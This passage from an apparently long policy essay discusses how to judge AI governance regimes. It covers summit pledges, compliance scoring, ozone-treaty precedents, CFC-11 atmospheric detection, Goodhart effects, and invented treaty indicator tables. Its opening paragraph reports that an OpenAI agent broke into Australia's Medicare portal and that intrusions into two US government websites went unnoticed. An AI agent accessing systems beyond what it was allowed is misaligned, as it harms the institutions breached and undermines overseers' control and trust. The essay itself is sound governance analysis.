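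OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, but its disclosures have been incomplete. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off its published list of incidents. It had also failed to notice intrusions into two American government websites, which researchers at the independent lab Transluce discovered. An evaluator should therefore treat the number of self-reported incidents as a minimum, and treat self-reported pauses with the same caution.

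### How often signatories keep their pledges

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

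Some of those zeros may be unfair, because a company can protect its weights well without describing how. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its pledge, the pledge gives them no assurance.

Companies' own progress reports have the opposite bias. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it was meeting its commitments. It described a committee that could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This power is useful, but the number of releases the committee had delayed would be better evidence.

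There is much more research on the promises that governments make at G7 and G20 summits. Researchers at the University of Toronto pick out the main commitments from each summit and check what every member has done about them by the next one. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage:

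compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2

On this scale, G20 members have averaged about 70%, and G7 members somewhat more. These figures are higher than the share of promises fully kept because the formula gives half credit for partial work. If 8 of 20 members keep a promise, 10 make a start and 2 do nothing, the average score is 0.3 and the published figure is 65%, although only 40% kept the promise.

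In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a stricter standard, comparing the G7's economic promises with later results such as inflation and growth. They found that countries had delivered about a third of what they had promised. This method can be too harsh, because results depend on much more than government policy. The difference between a third and more than two-thirds comes partly from the periods and promises covered, and partly from measuring impact instead of outputs.

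Both methods also fail to account for what a government would have done without the promise. The argument that Downs and colleagues made about treaties applies more strongly to communiqués, because a government that drafts its own promise can choose something it was going to do anyway and score 100% without changing its behavior.

### When soft agreements become binding

The best argument for taking communiqués seriously is that some binding rules began as vague ones. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to share research and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but they didn't have to cut any chemical. Two years later, under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. They later tightened this into a near-total phase-out, with regular reporting to check it. Someone who dismissed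 the Vienna Convention for lacking obligations would have missed the start of one of the most successful environmental agreements.

But the Vienna conference, unlike any AI summit so far, asked the United Nations to organise negotiations on a protocol limiting those chemicals, to be adopted in 1987 if possible. Two months after the conference, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments may have acted mainly because of that discovery, though the planned negotiations probably helped them act quickly.

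People also remember Vienna because a stronger agreement followed it. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments adopted a non-binding statement of principles on forests. Many hoped it would lead to a treaty, but there is still no global forest treaty. An evaluator measuring how often weak agreements lead to stronger ones would have to count cases like Rio as well.

The AI summits have had useful results apart from their texts. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) around the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own (now CAISI). Those two bodies ran many of the tests that show how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which experts nominated by about 30 countries review the evidence under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A treaty body would need shared science and experienced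 testers, which would take years to build from nothing. However, Britain had set up a frontier AI taskforce before the summit, so it might have created an institute anyway.

One AI pledge has even turned into law. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Bengio, quoted by Tech Monitor (2024), had called the Seoul commitments an important step that "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The summit probably made the law easier to pass by establishing that companies could do what the law would require. How much it helped is hard to estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such frameworks in 2023, before the summit, and legislators could have copied those.

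These examples justify watching what happens after a communiqué and funding the institutions that summits create. But they don't make the signing much better evidence, because nobody could have told from the signatures alone that Vienna would succeed and Rio would not.

### Events that would change the assessment

Some later events would be much more likely if governance is effective than if it is a pretence. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative, and each row starts from 20% confidence.

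| Event within two years | Chance if governance is effective | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another communiqué | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| All six accord companies hire an auditor on time | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| An auditor publishes a serious failing and the company delays a release | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| A government stops one of its own companies' training runs | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% |

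The last two events are informative because they require sacrifice. A government that stops a domestic company's training run gives up tax revenue and perhaps some advantage over rivals, which it would be unlikely to do for show. If no government stops a run within two years, confidence falls only to about 13%, because companies that expect enforcement may not start runs that officials would stop.

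The most valuable addition to the Geneva summit would be a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement by a fixed date, as at Vienna. After that, an evaluator could look for national laws that put the communiqué's wording into effect and set penalties, and for money to pay inspectors. The evaluator could also check each bill's history. If a parliament had a bill ready before the summit, the communiqué probably changed little. But if a government dropped its opposition to a bill just after signing, it may have felt bound by its signature.

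The White House accord offers an earlier chance to apply this. By 1 February 2027, anyone will be able to check which of the six companies named an auditor and adopted standards. More important evidence would come later if an auditor found that a company's controls had failed and the company held back a model it was about to release.

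## Reading the indicators together

An audit is more convincing when its readers can check it against data that the audited company didn't supply, and the same is true of a whole regime. The evidence on how to combine indicators comes from the ozone treaty and older rules on technology, and two hypothetical regimes show how combining them might work for AI.

### CFC-11 and the air measurements

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Countries reported close to zero production from 2006, but scientists measuring the gas in the air found signs that someone was still making it.

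Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote sites around the world. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, at a rate that scientists can estimate, so they can calculate how much is entering the air:

emissions = amount destroyed in a year − fall in the amount in the air

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by about 0.85% a year, which implied emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year. By 2015–2017 it was falling by only 0.4% a year. Emissions in 2014–2016 averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

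Changes in atmospheric circulation could also have slowed the fall, and the team estimated from its models that these changes might explain up to half of the apparent increase. But they couldn't explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which would happen if more gas were escaping in the north. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was new, unreported production.

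The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought and tested chemicals in China and found CFC-11 in the ingredients for foam. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports the group's explanation that small manufacturers had secretly gone back to the banned chemical because the treaty was also phasing out its replacements and their price had risen. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports, using data from stations in South Korea and Japan, that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because other regions have few stations.

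Inspection results alone would have been badly misleading. From 2010 to mid-2018, according to China Daily, Chinese authorities uncovered 14 CFC-11 cases involving 84 tonnes. In a national campaign in late 2018, they inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 products at ten, and identified two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. Those 29.9 tonnes equal less than 0.5 per cent of the increase in yearly emissions from eastern China, though the comparison is rough because it sets a quantity found by inspectors against a yearly flow.

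CFC-11 emissions still fell quickly. China gave its inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to informants. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a year, to 52,000. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that emissions from that region returned to their pre-2013 level.

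Montzka, quoted by the research institute CIRES, called the episode a major test that the treaty appears to have passed. That judgment fits the response, which came within about a year of the finding's publication and involved no formal penalty. This makes the case a useful exception to Poirier and Hoffman's result, which showed no measurable benefit from transparency provisions outside trade and finance. The treaty did worse at detection, since emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the finding, and people outside the treaty's institutions discovered the rise. By 2020 the illegal production had also added an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the amount stored, mostly in foam, which will leak for years.

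### Disagreement as an indicator

The gap between what members report and what outsiders measure is an indicator in its own right:

unexplained share = (independent estimate − reported amount) ÷ independent estimate

If a register lists 19 million H100-equivalents and an estimate from memory-chip shipments gives 20 million, the unexplained share is 5%. Estimates of the world's chip stock are too uncertain for a single 5% gap to mean much. A later rise to 15% under the same method is more worrying, because a constant error would affect both estimates equally.

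| Reported figure | Independent comparison | What a growing gap could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the register | Shipments of memory and packaging | Hidden chips |
| Chips that owners declare idle | Electricity use at the site | Undeclared jobs |
| Exports that one state declares | Imports that its trading partner declares | Smuggling |
| Largest declared training run | Capability of the newest models | An undeclared run, or better algorithms |

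An AI regime would have to rely on several partial checks, because a hidden training run leaves no trace that a distant monitoring station could detect. CFC-11, by contrast, mixes through the air worldwide, so a dozen stations can measure total emissions whoever is responsible.

Independent data can also clear a party suspected of breaking the rules. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that supports China's claim to have phased out a related gas.

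A gap between what members report and what independent measurements show can persist for years if members don't want to close it. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) gives a gap of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes between the emissions that reports can account for and those inferred from atmospheric measurements. By then 194 of the treaty's 198 parties (98%) had filed their annual data on time. Delegates argued over whether to mention eastern China in their decision, and removed the reference. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the gap persisted a year later and the parties couldn't agree on new monitoring stations. An evaluator should record how long each gap has been open and who is blocking the investigation.

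### Goodhart's law and misspecified rules

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once someone makes it a target, because people change their behaviour to suit it. For example, a carbon-credit scheme rewarded factories for destroying the gas HFC-23. Yang describes how this encouraged them to make more of the gas in order to destroy it, which would have made the scheme look very successful if judged by the number of tonnes destroyed.

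AI companies already respond to measures in this way. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026, Issues in Science and Technology) describes how companies organise whole development pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits. A company could game a limit on pretraining loss without changing its products much. Regulators have the same temptation. If a legislature judged an inspectorate by its number of visits, inspectors could make many short visits to sites they knew were compliant.

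A related problem can arise without any gaming. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, uses that name for cases in which a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The proxy may be too narrow and miss what the rule is for, or too broad and catch harmless things. It may also fit at first and stop fitting as technology changes.

In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that limit, and the government raised it repeatedly, including three times in 2000, when it reached 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work, but the government kept this type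 of limit until 2006.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows how a state can exploit a narrow term. It banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a full circuit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better-worded ban only in 1979.

An evaluator can look for this behaviour just below a legal limit. Suppose she estimates from sales records that the number of clusters with 13–16 H100-equivalents, just small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, has risen from 300 to 3,000 since the treaty began, while the number with 9–12 has hardly changed. In that case, many owners have probably split up larger clusters to avoid monitoring.

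### Making the measures harder to game

Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. Someone who hides chips from a register still has to buy memory, draw electricity and keep staff quiet. But if the licensed share, the research share and the size of the largest run all come from the company's own logs, one set of false logs would corrupt all three.

Random audits make false reports risky even when the authority can check only a few. Suppose a company saves $1 million by filing a false report, and the authority fully rechecks 2% of reports. If a recheck always exposes the lie, the penalty has to exceed $50 million for lying to cost more than it saves on average. If the authority rechecked 20% of reports, the penalty would only have to exceed $5 million.

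Thresholds need scheduled revisions. The misspecification paper recommends regular reviews, powers to update rules quickly, and clauses that state a rule's purpose to guide courts in interpreting it. It also acknowledges that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little empirical evidence on purpose clauses. US export controls on AI chips are a recent example of fast updating. After the United States restricted exports in October 2022, Nvidia sold China modified chips that complied with the limits. A year later the government announced a rule covering those chips too, and it took effect in less than a week. When an authority changes a measure, it should run the old and new versions together for at least a year so that people can tell whether a change in the results reflects a change in the world or in the method.

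Gasser and colleagues object that replacing each failed test with a better one always leaves oversight a step behind. They want oversight systems that can detect when their own instruments are losing accuracy. Planted violations would reveal this for inspections, and the check for clusters just below a limit would reveal it for thresholds.

Measurers should also be independent of those they measure. Parties to the ozone treaty can block monitoring stations that might embarrass them. An AI treaty could avoid this by fixing the measurement budget for ten years at the outset. It could fund companies' auditors from a levy and assign them by lot, so that no company chose or paid its own auditor.

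### When each indicator becomes informative

In year 1, the indicators mostly show whether the regime exists in practice. An evaluator can check whether the laws are in force, inspectors are at work and owners have registered their chips. Capability in that year still reflects training runs and chip orders from before the treaty, so it is poor evidence of whether the regime is working.

Changes in behaviour should appear in years 2 and 3, with companies cancelling training runs or ordering fewer chips, the authority refusing licences, and researchers moving to other fields.

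Outcomes, such as the pace of capability gains and the lead time of outsiders, become informative from about year 3, partly because random error can hide a slowdown before then. Suppose the frontier advanced 20 points a year on some index before the treaty and 15 afterwards, and random error in each year's figure has a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% margin of error on the average after *n* years is 1.96 × 4 ÷ √*n*, which is 7.8 points after one year, 5.5 after two and 4.5 after three. The 5-point slowdown would therefore exceed the margin of error only from the third year.

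Bad news matters at any point in this timetable. A confirmed training run above the limit is a breach whether it happens in month two or year four. If superintelligence could arrive within two years, outcome measures would come too late, and governments would have to act on changes in behaviour alone.

### Two invented regimes

This example compares two hypothetical treaties in separate worlds that start out alike. Both treaties ban further frontier development. Before each treaty, the best model gained 20 index points a year. The official licensed share is the proportion of chips known to the authority that are licensed. Unexplained chips are chips that an independent estimate includes but the authority doesn't know about. Lead times are as of the end of each year.

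The broad treaty has many members and a busy inspectorate.

| Broad treaty | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 90 | 110 | 130 | 145 | 150 |
| Inspections | 300 | 900 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Official licensed share | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Unexplained chips | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Training runs refused or cancelled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
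| Capability gain (points) | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| Outsiders' lead time (years) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The narrow treaty has few members, but they include the countries with most of the chips and developers.

| Narrow treaty | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Inspections | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Official licensed share | 60% | 70% | 78% | 83% | 86% |
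| Unexplained chips | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Training runs refused or cancelled | 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Capability gain (points) | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Outsiders' lead time (years) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

At the end of year 1, the broad treaty looks better on almost every indicator, including unexplained chips, but an evaluator can't yet judge either treaty. The evaluator should start to doubt the broad treaty in year 2, when it stops no training runs and the narrow treaty stops six. Companies may no longer dare to plan such runs under the broad treaty, so the evaluator should check their budgets and chip orders. If companies are still preparing larger runs, the licences aren't restraining them.

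Evaluators should revise their assessment of the broad treaty in year 3, because capability has risen by an average of 20 points a year, the same rate as before, and the share of unexplained chips has more than doubled. Correcting the official licensed share for unexplained chips gives 85% in year 3, 84% in year 4 and 81% in year 5, so the real share is falling while the official one rises. The corrected share under the narrow treaty is almost the same in year 5, at 82%, but capability is rising eleven times as fast under the broad treaty, whose authority approves nearly every run.

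The lead times support the same conclusion. Under the broad treaty, the date when outsiders would reach the banned level hardly moves, from the end of year 5 to early in year 6. Under the narrow treaty, it moves to early in year 12.

Other evidence could still overturn both verdicts. If the frontier would have advanced 40 points a year without the broad treaty, the gain of 22 in year 5 would give that treaty a respectable Oslo-Potsdam score of 0.45. The narrow treaty would look much worse if small standard training runs showed that algorithms were improving as fast as ever, because there would then be an overhang that the flat curve doesn't show. An investment slump that began before the narrow treaty would also weaken the case that the treaty flattened the curve.

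Tallying the indicators to pick a winner would be a mistake, because the result depends on who chooses the list. In year 5, the broad treaty leads on three rows and the narrow one on four. If the list also included rows for communiqués and new laws, the broad treaty would probably lead five to four.

### Costs and abuse

Neither table includes the harm a regime does. To assess forgone uses, evaluators can count the medical and scientific projects that the authority refused, measure how long the others waited, and check whether similar projects went ahead in non-member states. These records won't include projects that nobody proposed, so evaluators should also survey researchers anonymously about what they gave up.

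Rules that are too broad can endanger the regime. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace it. If independent reviewers found that most of the projects an AI authority refused were harmless, a similar backlash could follow.

Concentration of power is easier to measure. The evaluator can track the share of licensed compute that the three largest holders control and the number of new licence holders each year. These measures should include governments, because if a regime stopped every company but exempted military data centres, commercial models could stop improving while one state built a much stronger model.

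Misuse of inspections is harder to detect, but the results of searches offer a clue. Suppose inspectors find violations at 20% of the companies they search, but at only 2% of those whose owners have criticised the government. They are probably searching the critics on weaker evidence. Critics who expect a search may also be more careful to comply, so the difference justifies an outside review but doesn't prove abuse. The evaluator should also record leaks of trade secrets and complaints that an independent body upholds.

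It is better to publish these losses beside the benefits than to subtract one from the other. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years will accept losses that someone who expects it in fifty would not, and a single net score would hide that disagreement.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

With enough indicators, almost any regime will look good on at least one. Suppose a useless regime has ten independent indicators, each with a 20% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Officials could publicize only that indicator, and opponents of a successful regime could do the same with its worst one.

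Governments can limit this by writing down, before the regime begins, which results would count as failure. In the CFC-11 case, earlier scientific assessments had already published projections of how fast the gas should decline, so the scientists couldn't be accused of choosing their baseline after seeing the data.

For a halt, the criteria at the end of year 3 might be these:

- capability in years 2 and 3 rose at more than three-quarters of its earlier pace;
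- the unexplained share of chips is above 5% and has risen two years running;
- the date at which outsiders would reach the banned level has moved back by less than a year;
- half of the applicants for medical licences wait more than six months.

The broad treaty fails the first three criteria, and the narrow one passes them. The narrow treaty would have failed the second criterion without the words "and has risen two years running", because its unexplained share was still 6%. Negotiators should therefore test their criteria on invented cases before adopting them.

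Failure should lead to a public review with a deadline, not automatic repeal. A failing limit may need to be tightened, and repealing it could release an overhang at the worst moment. The treaty's critics should help write the criteria, because its supporters may set ones that are too easy to meet, just as governments choose promises they already meant to keep.

The criteria will become targets as well. The authority can publish the criteria but keep secret which sites and tests it will use to check compliance. Governments will sometimes have good reason to change a criterion as the technology changes, but when they do, they should also publish the result under the old one.
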